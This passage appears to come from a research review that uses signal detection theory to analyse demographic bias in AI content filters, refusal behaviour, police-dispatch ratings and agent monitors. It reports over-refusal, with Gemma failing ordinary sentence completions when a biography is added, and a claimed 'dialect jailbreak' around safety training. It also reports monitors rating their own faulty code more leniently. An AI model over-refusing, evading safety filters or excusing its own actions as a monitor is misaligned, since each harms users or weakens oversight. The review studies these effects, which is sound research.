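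The calculation of d′ and c has a related problem. The instructions for translating harmful prompts, but not harmless ones, told GPT-5.4 to keep the original details and terminology, because it might otherwise have refused to translate the harmful prompts or softened them. In Chicano English, the harmful translations had a CLIP similarity of 0.90 to their originals, but the harmless ones had only 0.61, barely above the 0.56 for two different harmless prompts on the same subject. The hit rate and the false alarm rate therefore come from translations of different quality, which could partly explain the apparent loss of sensitivity in Chicano English. African American English had a smaller mismatch (0.81 and 0.69), so the evidence for its criterion shift is stronger.

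The label "harmful" is also broad. More than a third of the harmful prompts involved cartoon characters, logos, political figures or political metaphors, which a filter for sexual or violent content has no obvious reason to flag. The measured detection rates may therefore understate how well all three filters detect the content they were built to flag, although this affects every dialect equally.

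Finally, these are image requests, and two of the three filters date from 2022 and 2024. An image prompt describes a scene and reveals almost nothing about what its author intends to do. The results show that dialect alone can make a text filter more likely to flag a prompt, but current guard models might treat a fireworks question in African American English quite differently.

### User biographies and sensitive requests

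The 2024 study by Li and colleagues found that a user's stated politics did not significantly change how often GPT-3.5 refused requests for censored or illegal information, but other biographical details did. The model refused Asian-American personas more often than those from the other ethnic groups, female personas more often than male ones, and personas aged 55 to 64 less often than younger ones. It also refused Los Angeles Chargers fans 5 percentage points more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans.

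The ethnic differences are less secure than their p-values suggest. Only five biographies represented each group, all written by GPT-3.5 in one batch. When Li and colleagues compared two batches for Black users, and two for White users, refusals of censored requests differed significantly between batches for the same race. Other details in the biographies, perhaps a job or a hobby, therefore affected refusals. There were also systematic differences between groups. Asian Americans' biographies always named the country their family had come from, which Black and White Americans' biographies might not, and only the women's biographies mentioned gender.

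A later study, *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), found a racial difference in the other direction. The researchers built requests for help with crimes from real court cases and added a description of the user. In the American part of the test, GPT-4o and o3-mini helped non-White users more often than White ones, by 2.7 to 6.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.0 to 5.4 points for o3-mini (95% intervals). Both models also helped users without a religion more often than religious users.

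Every request in that test was illicit, so a helpful answer counts as a miss. If the models were more inclined to treat non-White users as dangerous, they should have refused them more often, so the result is evidence against a simple version of shooter bias for stated race. But Wang and colleagues pooled Latin, African, Asian and Native Americans into one group, which could hide differences among them. The test also included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether these users also got fewer false alarms.

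The two studies' results are more consistent on age. GPT-3.5 was least likely to refuse the oldest personas, and in the Chinese part of the later test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave more illicit help to elderly people than to young adults. In the American part, the age differences weren't significant.

### Saying "I'm Black" and writing in dialect

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared a stated identity with a dialect in the same experiment. They took about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked two models for a one-sentence response to each. In three conditions, the request was in standard English and began with a biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Two others had no biography and used African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, for the instruction. The last condition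 used standard English with no biography.

One of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, never refused, so the refusal results come only from Gemma 3 12B. Each condition had 2,201 prompts.

| Condition | Soft refusals | Hard refusals |
|---|---|---|
| States "Black" | 630 (28.6%) | 7 |
| States "White" | 440 (20.0%) | 15 |
| States "Singaporean" | 408 (18.5%) | 6 |
| African American English | 116 (5.3%) | 3 |
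| Singlish | 16 (0.7%) | 2 |
| Plain standard English | 95 (4.3%) | 5 |

In a hard refusal, the model says it can't or won't help. In a soft refusal, it fails to complete the sentence without saying it won't help, typically by asking for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías argue that a stated identity triggers the model's safety training, and that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that gets around it.

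The denominators are sound, but the soft refusals are poor evidence that the model saw a safety risk. One of the prompts was "Anarchism in Egypt refers both to the historical", and an assistant with no safety concern might ask for the rest of that sentence. It's reasonable to count this as a failure to do the task, and a user who has to ask again gets worse service.

The order was reversed for hard refusals, which are closer to a safety judgment, with 15 for the White biography and 7 for the Black one. A difference this large could easily arise by chance, and the experiment found no sign that the model treated the Black user as more dangerous.

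The Black biography drew 190 more soft refusals than the White one, a gap far too large to be chance in this sample, although the biographies differed by only one word and the requests were identical. Having a biography at all had a larger effect than the race in it. Soft refusals rose from 4.3% with the plain instruction to 20.0% with the White biography, and by a further 8.6 points with the Black one. Perhaps the biography made the model more conversational, and so more likely to ask a question back. Some of Gemma's completed answers to users with a biography also ended with chatty offers of more help.

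The "dialect jailbreak" depends on the choice of baseline. African American English drew far fewer soft refusals than the Black biography, but slightly more than standard English without a biography, which is the natural comparison. Singlish was the only dialect that drew fewer than that baseline. Although the experiment collected thousands of replies, it used only one fixed instruction for each dialect, placed before every unfinished sentence, so a different wording might have given a different result. The researchers also never combined the cues, for instance by having a user write in African American English and state that they were Black.

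### Why the cues are not interchangeable

An auditor could test how a monitor treats Black users by giving the user a first name common among Black people, rewriting the message in African American English, or adding "I'm Black". Whether these three methods measure the same thing is a question of construct validity, which means whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different cues to a user's race change a model's answers in the same way. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 a total of 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. They signaled that a user was Black or White through a first name, a stated identity or the history of an earlier conversation, and used African American English as a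 fourth cue. For each question, they measured how far a cue moved the answer from the model's answer without any cue, then correlated the shifts from different cues across questions. If two cues for the same group work alike, they should move the same answers in the same direction, and the correlation should be close to 1.

Names from different lists had similar effects, with a correlation of about 0.99. Names and stated identities correlated at 0.84, perhaps partly because both appeared as a saved "memory" about the user. Dialect correlated with the other cues at only about 0.49.

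The way the prompt signaled race affected the pattern of answers more than the race it signaled. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but the shifts for the same group under different types of cue had a correlation of only 0.66.

This makes conclusions about bias unstable. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least one cue showed Black users getting significantly higher outcomes than White users while another showed the reverse. In about a third of cases, an auditor who used a single cue would have reached a different conclusion about the direction of the racial difference than most cues supported, and this happened most often with dialect.

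Some cues barely signal race to the model. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99.3% of prompts with a stated Black identity but only 9.7% of those in African American English. For names, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list used. If a test that uses names finds no difference, this could therefore mean that the model treats Black and White users equally, or that it usually didn't infer race from the names.

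Another reason is that each cue brings other things with it. Dialect changes vocabulary, grammar and formality, while an old conversation adds length and new topics. Reading difficulty, as measured by a standard formula, helped predict the answers in all nine combinations. The clearest case is OLMo 2, which never guessed that a writer of African American English was Black and yet had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. Its answers seem to have depended on the form of the text, with no inference about race in between. (A model's stated guess is not a direct view of its internal workings, so an unstated inference remains possible.)

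These correlations come from salary advice and may not hold for a guard model that detects threats, but they raise the same problem of interpretation. NSFW-T's threshold was lower for African American English, which doesn't show that the filter associates Black people with danger. People whose messages are wrongly flagged are no better off if the cause is different, but the filter may associate certain spellings with text that people had labeled as toxic, as the classifiers did in 2019.

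People rarely state their race before asking a question, so dialect is a more realistic cue than a biography for a guard that receives one message at a time. If a chatbot saves facts about its users, a stated identity could affect every later conversation. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each result separately, because an average could hide effects in opposite directions.

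## Does a suspect's described identity change the threat level a model assigns?

A suspect's described identity sometimes changes the threat level a model assigns, but not in a consistent direction. When language models ranked emergency calls by urgency, describing the suspect as Muslim or Black made almost no difference if the call reported violence in progress. When the danger was unclear, the same descriptions raised the priority of some calls and lowered the priority of others. Vision models often label people in photographs or video as threatening without evidence, but tests so far show no clear pattern by race.

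### An audit of emergency calls

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a text-based decision much like the one in the shooting task. The models read transcripts of invented 911 calls and chose how urgently the police should respond. Some American call centers already use AI to sort non-emergency calls, and a survey of 774 centers found that one in four dispatcher posts was vacant between 2019 and 2022. However, the audit tested general-purpose models, not a product that any center uses.

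The choices came from the Police Priority Dispatch System, a scale that American call centers use. The audit merged two of its six levels and scored the resulting five from 1 to 5.

| Level | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| OMEGA | 1 | No officer needed |
| ALPHA | 2 | Routine report or follow-up |
| BRAVO | 3 | Past crime, minor hazard or possible danger that nobody witnessed |
| DELTA | 4 | Crime in progress or just over, or a potentially violent suspect |
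| ECHO | 5 | Specific immediate danger that needs specialized staff |

The test used 15 pairs of calls, five each for religion, gender and race. In the religion pairs, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other didn't. In the race pairs, the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or gave no race. The gender pairs compared a woman with a man. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, rated every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 answers. The models were told to judge only the incident.

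For each combination of model, call and language, Guey and colleagues measured how much adding the identity cue changed the average threat score. Ignoring direction, the average shift was 0.015 levels for the six calls about violence in progress and 0.207 levels for the nine ambiguous calls, such as those about loitering or an abandoned bag. The shift was at least half a level in 34 of the 330 combinations, all of which involved ambiguous calls.

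### Why the ambiguous calls stand out

The pattern resembles that of police officers in a simulator, who showed bias only in ambiguous encounters. Human dispatchers also find unclear calls harder. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of in-progress calls but only 83% of the others.

The very small p-value that Guey and colleagues report for this pattern (5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) is weak evidence for it. They planned to include calls of varying severity, but they describe the two groups only after the results, by noting which calls produced almost no shift and then what those calls had in common. Testing for a difference between groups chosen this way is close to circular.

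Still, the grouping isn't arbitrary. All six low-shift calls report violence in progress, and the only borderline case among the other nine is a drunk man harassing people outside a bar. If the researchers had fixed the groups in advance, the probability of the six violent calls showing the six smallest shifts by chance would have been 1 in 5,005.

A ceiling effect could also produce the pattern, even if a Muslim cue raised the model's estimate of urgency equally in every call. Suppose the model rounds that estimate to the nearest level and the cue always adds 0.2. A stabbing might go from 4.1 to 4.3 and stay at DELTA, while an abandoned bag goes from 3.4 to 3.6 and moves from BRAVO to DELTA. Calls already at DELTA can rarely go higher, because dispatchers reserve ECHO for fewer than one call in 10,000.

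Guey and colleagues report that every model rated the six violent calls DELTA. The researchers had written one of the six, an office hostage situation with confirmed casualties, as an ECHO call, so the models' agreement doesn't show that their ratings were right. Comparing the probabilities a model gives to each label could reveal shifts too small to change the label. But the label matters more to the person the caller is describing, because it determines what the police do.

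### The same cue in different calls

The next table gives the average shift across all 11 models for the most informative calls.

| Call | Cue | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a backpack in a subway station | Muslim | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| Man with a backpack stands near a monument | Muslim | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| Man follows the caller home | Black man | −0.220 | −0.110 |
| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Black man | +0.116 | +0.062 |
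| Overnight bicycle theft | Black man | −0.029 | +0.022 |

The call about an abandoned bag is the closest parallel to shooter bias. In English, nine of the 11 models gave the call a higher priority when the man seemed Muslim, and one gave it a lower priority. ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, raised the priority by almost a full level.

The monument result, by contrast, depends heavily on two models. In Mandarin, Claude lowered the priority by 2.0 levels and DeepSeek by 1.5, while the other nine models raised it by an average of about 0.07. In English, Claude's drop of 1.7 levels accounts for about two-thirds of the average drop.

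The audit ranks Claude second only to DeepSeek in overall bias, but more than half of Claude's total comes from the monument call in the two languages, where the religious cue made the model less likely to treat the man as an emergency. That is still a large effect of religion on a police response, though a reader who saw only the ranking would probably assume the cue made the model more likely to do so.

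The evidence on race rests mainly on two calls with opposite results. In English, describing the man who followed the caller home as Black lowered the priority in seven of 11 models, while describing the drunk man outside the bar as Black raised it in five and lowered it in none. Neither effect was significant in Mandarin. Across all the race calls, the average shift in priority, regardless of direction, was about twice as large in English (0.109) as in Mandarin (0.055).

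The victim's gender affected priority more than the suspect's did. A caller who was followed home got a higher priority if she was a woman, by 0.267 levels in English and 0.368 in Mandarin. An armed hostage-taking in a gym got the same average priority whether the suspect was a man or a woman.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

The race calls have no "White man" version. Adding "a Black man" to a call that mentions no race both names a group and gives the police a more detailed description. The religion calls have the same problem, since no version mentions a cross or a baseball cap. The audit also counts a turban as a sign of Islam, although many men who wear one in the United States are Sikh.

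The audit also doesn't establish which priority is correct, so its results can't be used to calculate a hit rate, a false alarm rate, d′ or c. If a man standing near a monument doesn't warrant an urgent response, a model that lowers the priority when the man is described as Muslim has corrected an error it makes about everyone else. The change in priority shows that the model treats the two people unequally, but not which one it misjudged.

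The 30 runs also provide much less information than 30 independent trials would. They all used the same description of the incident and differed only in the caller's opening and closing words, such as "Hi, can you hear me?" There were ten pairs of openings and closings, and each pair ran three times at temperature zero. Such repeats are not independent.

A more cautious test counts each model once. For the abandoned bag, nine models showed an increase and one a decrease, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. For the bar, five showed an increase and none a decrease, which gives 0.06. Even this test overstates the evidence if, as is likely, the models learned from much of the same text. Agreement among models about one bag is also weak evidence of how they would treat Muslim suspects in other calls.

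*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) also reports anti-Muslim bias in language models' decisions, but the caption of its results table describes the numbers as "illustrative placeholders", so they can't serve as evidence here.

### Stereotype, over-correction or added detail

Stereotypes fit only some of these results. One that links Muslims with terrorism is the obvious explanation for the result in the abandoned-bag scenario, but it should also raise the priority of a man with a backpack who spends half an hour beside a monument, and that priority fell on average. A stereotype of Black men as dangerous fits the result in the bar scenario but not the result for the man who followed the caller home.

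Over-correction would explain the cases where a model took a threat less seriously when the suspect belonged to a minority. Developers train models not to link minorities with crime, and a model might apply this lesson too broadly. Guey and colleagues raise this possibility but say they can't confirm or rule it out with their data.

Apart from over-correction, a dispatcher might discount a call because the description casts doubt on the caller's reasons for calling. If a caller's only complaint is that a man is standing near a monument, mentioning that he wears Islamic dress suggests that the dress is what worried the caller, and a sensible dispatcher could treat the call as less credible. An abandoned bag is a concrete hazard whoever left it, so there is less reason to discount that call. This would explain the contrast between the two religion calls, but not the extra urgency the bag received.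 An auditor could test the idea by having the dispatcher ask for a description, so that the caller doesn't volunteer it.

The remaining possibility is that models react to any added detail, as some classifiers seem to react to unusual phrases. Testing more descriptions of the suspect would help separate these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts, compared with a call with no description.

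| Explanation | "A Black man" | "A White man" | "A man in a red jacket" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | Higher priority | No change | No change |
| Over-correction | Lower priority | No change | No change |
| Added detail | Some shift | Same shift | Same shift |

Studies of other decisions make over-correction plausible. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed details in job, loan and university applications and looked for effects on seven models' decisions that rarely appeared in their reasoning. All the racial effects they found in hiring favored Black candidates, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. On loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. But these were choices about whom to help, and a model could favor minority applicants yet still be quicker to suspect them of a crime.

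*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after safety training, as a direct test of over-correction requires. When the model was asked directly whether "black" goes with weapons, guilt and other negative ideas, its rate of agreement fell from 49.6% to 8.1% after the training. But when it had to pair "black" and "white" with words from a list, the share of answers that put "black" with the negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

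Sun and colleagues interpret this as an increase in hidden racial bias. They argue that the trained model treats "black" as a color, so it doesn't apply what it learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. But if so, its answers may be about colors rather than race. When the prompt explicitly mentioned color, the figure was almost the same, 93.6%.

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study that used this kind of prompt, gives an example where it is hard to tell whether the model was responding to race or color. The model paired a revolver and a rifle with "black" and ice cream with "white", which could simply reflect the objects' colors. But it also paired a camera and a phone with "white", even though those are often black.

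With names that clearly suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model in Sun and colleagues' study chose the anti-Black pairing only 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected with no preference. Over-correction would shift the rate in this direction. This is the study's most relevant result for dispatch because "a Black man" in a 911 call is just as clear a cue to race.

Other evidence also points against over-correction. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for the AI security company Enkrypt AI. The models refused 13.6% of fill-in-the-blank questions that attached a negative trait to a racial group, compared with 3.4% for positive traits. When they answered, they almost always chose the stereotype. If safety training works mainly through refusals, it should have little effect in the dispatch task, where the models had to choose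 one of five words and almost never refused. But the pattern varies by model and question. When asked which of two scenarios was more plausible, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the stereotypical one only 15.6% of the time.

No single explanation fits all the dispatch results. Over-correction could plausibly explain the results for the man who followed the caller home and Claude's answers about the monument, but not why most models treated a Muslim's abandoned bag as more urgent. The models may well combine a stereotype with training against it, and the balance between the two could depend on the wording of the call.

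### Calling the police on a doorbell video

An earlier study, *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024), used video instead of written descriptions of suspects. It gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet frames from 928 videos that Amazon Ring owners had shared online. Each showed one person near a home, and hired annotators identified a theft or break-in in 39% of the videos. The researchers asked each model three times whether the police should be called, and compared the answers for majority-White neighborhoods with those for the rest.

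These videos have labels, so we can calculate d′ and c by treating a video with a crime as a real threat and a "yes" as a flag.

| Model | Neighborhood | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Majority White | 35.3% | 11.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 | Majority minority | 42.4% | 13.6% | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Gemini | Majority White | 64.7% | 38.1% | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Gemini | Majority minority | 51.8% | 39.2% | 0.32 | 0.11 |
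| Claude | Majority White | 47.9% | 42.0% | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Claude | Majority minority | 45.4% | 45.1% | 0.01 | 0.12 |

All three models did poorly at this task, and Claude did little better than chance. Gemini raised about as many false alarms in both types of neighborhood but missed more crimes in minority neighborhoods, so it would protect residents there less. GPT-4 instead appears to have had a lower threshold for raising alarms in minority neighborhoods, but it refused to answer 81% of the time, and neither of its differences between neighborhoods was statistically significant.

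Jain and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for the activity, the time of day, the person's appearance and other features of the neighborhood. GPT-4 was 31 percentage points less likely to answer "yes" for an entirely White neighborhood than for one with no White residents, and Gemini was 16 points less likely. Claude's difference was smaller and not significant. Gemini's result seems to contradict the table, where it recommended calling the police more often for crimes in White neighborhoods, so its neighborhood effect depends on the method of analysis.

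The prompt didn't name the neighborhood, so the models must have reacted to something visible, perhaps the houses or the street. The researchers couldn't change the neighborhood while keeping everything else in a video the same, so race might not be the cause.

The person's own skin tone mattered much less. Dark skin lowered the chance of a "yes" by 1 point for GPT-4 and 6 for Gemini, and raised it by 4 for Claude. Only Gemini's difference was significant. Gemini also gave more noncommittal answers about dark-skinned people, which helps explain its lower figure. Nighttime, by comparison, added 33 to 48 points. Jain and colleagues suspect that skin tone had little effect because developers had paid so much attention to it. If so, biases that developers haven't looked for might remain.

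### Faces, photographs and weapons

Vision models sometimes report weapons that aren't there. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) tested models on closely matched AI-generated pictures of Black and White men and women. One model, mPLUG-Owl, described a nonexistent handgun in the picture of a Black man and a nonexistent knife in the picture of a White woman. Single errors like these don't show whether the problem depends on race.

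A much larger test found small racial differences in threat judgments. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed eight vision models 1,505 photographs of real faces. Nine multiple-choice questions concerned crime and policing, such as whether the person posed a security threat or whether an object in the picture could be mistaken for a weapon. A cropped face doesn't show enough to answer most of these, so the correct response was usually "cannot tell".

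The share of unfavorable answers to these questions differed by an average of 2.1 points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates. Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of five groups, especially since one group had only 83 photographs. Khazaie and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the gap could have arisen without any racial bias. The effect on the threat or weapon question could also be larger than 2.1 points, since that figure is an average across all nine questions.

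Unfounded judgments were a much bigger problem. On the nine questions, GPT-5.2 gave the correct response 86.4% of the time and Llama 3.2 Vision only 7.0%. A model that guesses about nearly every face can have a small racial gap and still be useless as a monitor. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) tested vision models on bail decisions and found the same problem. The models denied bail to most of the people who deserved it, whether Black or White, male or female. In about 68% of these wrongful denials, the model's stated confidence was high.

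Researchers have also begun to test AI on real police footage, but not for racial differences. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, evaluated four systems on 27 recordings from British officers' body cameras. For the best system overall, 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the recording. The annotators did not label anyone's perceived race, so the study can't show whether such errors vary with it.

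None of these studies tests whether changing only a person's race affects whether the object in their hand is identified as a gun. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert, 2026) shows how this could be done, with videos that differ only in the person's skin tone. One model labeled a light-skinned person's movement "cartwheeling" but labeled the same movement by a dark-skinned person "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art. Researchers could use the same technique to show one figure pulling a phone from a pocket, varying only the skin tone, a control that the 2002 shooting task lacked.

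## Do models trust or suspect an AI agent because of its label?

Language models often trust an AI agent more when its label places it in their own group, and a name or persona can also change how much they believe it. It is unknown whether a label makes a monitor suspicious. No published study appears to have added a demographic cue to a monitored agent, kept its actions the same, and measured how often the monitor flagged harmless actions.

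The available experiments measure whose answers models accept, whom they share points with and whose work they score highly, rather than whom they suspect. Low trust is only loosely related to suspicion, because a model can reject a colleague's answer to a chemistry question without judging them dangerous.

### Names and personas

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) had ten language models play Mini-Mafia, a short, four-player version of the party game Mafia. One player is secretly the mafioso, one is the detective and two are villagers. The mafioso kills a villager, the detective learns who the mafioso is, and the three survivors talk for two rounds before voting to arrest someone. The surviving villager has to work out which of the other two is lying, so the game involves suspicion as well as trust.

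The players were named Alice, Bob, Charlie and Diana. Across 14,000 games, Bob won 55.96% of the time and Diana 53.76%. That 2.2-point gap (standard error 0.68) is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for the six possible pairs of names. Gender doesn't seem to explain it, since Alice came second and Charlie third, and the male names averaged only 0.4 points more than the female ones, which is within the margin of error. Speaking last helped a detective far more, by 7.1 points.

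These win rates combine all the roles, so we can only infer that the models trusted Bob more. Splitting them by role could separate how readily the models believe a player (the criterion) from how well they tell lies from truth (sensitivity). If models simply believe Bob more readily, Bob should win more often both as a lying mafioso and as a truthful detective.

*From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) is the closest to the missing study. The researchers gave two agents opposing, pre-written answers to a graduate-level science question. The first agent had a persona, such as "woman" or "Black", which the second agent knew about. The researchers changed the persona, kept the answers fixed and counted how often the second agent switched to the first agent's answer. They also ran a persuasion task on disputed claims.

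Across three models and both tasks, the most and least trusted personas differed by 6.7 points on average. White personas were the least trusted race in all six combinations of model and task, and men were the least trusted gender in four. If lower trust led to more flags, this pattern would be the opposite of shooter bias.

On the science questions, one of the two agents always had the correct answer, so we can calculate d′ and c. The table shows both for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the widest gaps on these questions. A "hit" here means accepting a correct answer, and a lower c means the model accepts answers more readily.

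| Partner's persona | Accepted correct answer | Accepted wrong answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 27.9% | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| White | 58.0% | 34.1% | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Black | 66.6% | 42.4% | 0.62 | −0.12 |
| Man | 56.0% | 31.2% | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Woman | 65.9% | 39.8% | 0.67 | −0.08 |

The persona changed the criterion and left sensitivity about the same. Gemini accepted more answers from a Black persona than from a White one, whether they were right or wrong. With 455 questions, the difference in c between those two personas is 0.22, with a margin of error of about ±0.12. The margin for d′ is about ±0.24, so a modest difference in sensitivity could have gone unnoticed. (The published tables are inconsistent about which rate belongs to correct answers. Swapping the two would reverse the sign of d′ but leave c unchanged.)

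Code review is closer to a monitor's job, because the reviewer approves or rejects code. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) reports that language models approved 70.6% of code submissions by women and 62.9% of those by men, although the code was about equally correct. The submissions came from people rather than AI agents. The women and men had also written different code, so some other difference between the submissions could explain the gap.

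Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had three models score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename. On average, "Document_from_Chen" scored 0.05 points lower than "Document_from_Sergey" with two of the models and no differently with the third. The differences were larger for some individual documents. Gemini 4 Argon gave the "Chen" version 0.24 points more for an exam answer but 0.35 less for a book extract. The study collected 10,944 scores, but it used only four documents, so it can't show how the name would affect other documents. It also had no correct scores to compare against, so it can't separate sensitivity (d′) from response bias (c).

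### Own group and other group

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight models would abandon their own answer when seven other participants all gave the same wrong one. With no group labels, the models gave in 13.3% of the time. The researchers then assigned the model and the other participants to groups in three ways.

| Grouping | Majority from own group | Majority from other group |
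|---|---|---|
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Same or different model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The meaningless color groups had the largest effect. Of the six changes from 13.3%, only the rise for a majority from the same model family and the fall for a human majority were not significant. When the models reasoned before answering, they gave in less often overall, and most of the group effects disappeared.

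This experiment measures trust but can't separate a model's criterion from its sensitivity, because the majority was always wrong. A model that ignores Group Green just because it is Green will look better at spotting errors. Including majorities that were right would show whether the model also rejects correct answers from Group Green.

When a participant from the other group gave the right answer, the models followed their own group's wrong majority even more often, 21.4% of the time. If monitors behave the same way, a second monitor's warning could be less useful when it carries another company's name.

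Group labels also affect how agents share points, though much less when agents can keep some for themselves. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) placed agents in two arbitrarily named groups and asked each to divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Favoritism is the number of points given to the agent's own group member minus the number given to the other. In the twelve models that clearly reacted to the label, it typically produced about 6 points of favoritism when agents couldn't keep any points and about 2 when they could. Some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no label effect in either version.

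Favoritism depended more on how agents had seen their group behave. A history of ten rounds in which agents shared points added about 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism in 11 of 15 OpenAI models, and the favoritism extended to strangers with the same label. It reversed when the history showed an agent's own group favoring the other group. When an individual's record conflicted with the group label, eleven models relied on the record and the four smallest relied on the label.

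These results concern cooperation, and there is no correct way to divide the points, so d′ and c don't apply. They suggest that testing a monitor on one isolated action could miss some of the bias, because a monitor that has just seen several bad actions by agents with one label might become more suspicious of the next agent with that label.

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents treat people as outsiders. In the experiment, 64 agents chose among 13 ways of dividing points, where a gain for one recipient was a loss for the other. The agents favored their own group when everyone was an AI agent, but the favoritism was no longer significant when the prompt described the other group as entirely human. Soffer and colleagues' result for human majorities is consistent with this.

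*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that models, like people, prefer literary passages labeled as human-written. That result doesn't fit a general preference for other AI systems, although judging literary style may have little to do with believing someone's answer.

### A model's own work

Agents sometimes check their own actions, so a model that is lenient toward its own work could miss threats. Part of the apparent leniency in earlier research may reflect better work by some models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models pick 20 story elements from a list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average, but this preference disappeared when the researchers adjusted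 for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections.

Selections described as "your own" scored about 4.9, and those described as from "another language model" scored about 4.5, regardless of who had actually made them. All ten judges showed this pattern. The selections have no correct score, so the study can't show whether the label made the judges worse at telling good selections from bad ones.

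Company names don't produce the same consistent favor. In Popov's study, Gemini scored documents labeled with its own name slightly higher than those labeled with a rival's, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models did the reverse. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) had four models rate plans for defending computer networks and swapped the model names credited on the plans. When a plan carried the judge's own name, its score on a six-point scale changed by an average of zero, with a range from +0.33 for ChatGPT to −0.26 for Gemini.

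*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to real monitoring, in which models rated code and computer actions for correctness or risk. Telling a monitor that it had written insecure code, or that another model had, typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of 10. This is compatible with the 0.4 points that Chae and colleagues found on a shorter scale.

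Ratings changed much more when the monitor judged an action it had produced in the same conversation. On code that either passed or failed its tests, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.99 to between 0.89 and 0.92. If the scores for good and bad code have equal spreads, that is a fall in d′ from about 3.3 to between 1.7 and 2.0. The models raised their ratings of faulty code more than their ratings of working code, so the monitor became less able to tell the two apart.

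In the coding tests, the effect was weak or absent when another model had written the code, even if the conversation presented that code as the monitor's own. The label therefore explains the results less well than two other possibilities: that the monitor is committed to an action it has just taken, or that it recognizes its own work.

### When a label should matter

An arbitrary label, such as "Group Blue" or a human-sounding first name, gives no information about whether an agent's action is dangerous, so a monitor that changes its criterion because of the label is making a mistake. But an agent's maker or permissions can be informative. One company's agents may delete files without authorization more often than another's, and a delete command is riskier from an agent that can reach a customer database than from one confined to a test folder.

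Signal detection theory shows how much an informative label should shift a monitor's criterion. Suppose one in 1,000 actions by maker A's agents is dangerous, compared with one in 250 for maker B, and each type of error does the same harm for both makers. The odds of danger are about four times as high for B. For a monitor with a d′ of 2.93, the best criterion is therefore lower for B by ln(4)/2.93, or about 0.47. Using the same criterion for both makers would ignore useful evidence, while lowering it by 1.5 for B would be an overreaction.

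A label can also seem informative when it isn't. When Malacaria and Zhang called a deliberately poor defense plan "optimal", its average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44 out of 6, although the judges could see the whole plan. The best plan's rating rose from 4.82 to 5.80 when it was called "optimal" and fell by 0.44 points when it was called "poor". Calling both plans "optimal" therefore narrowed the gap between them from 3.06 points to 2.36. The judges could have become less sensitive to the difference, but the best plan was also already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. The study measured scoring, and average scores alone aren't enough to calculate d′ or c.

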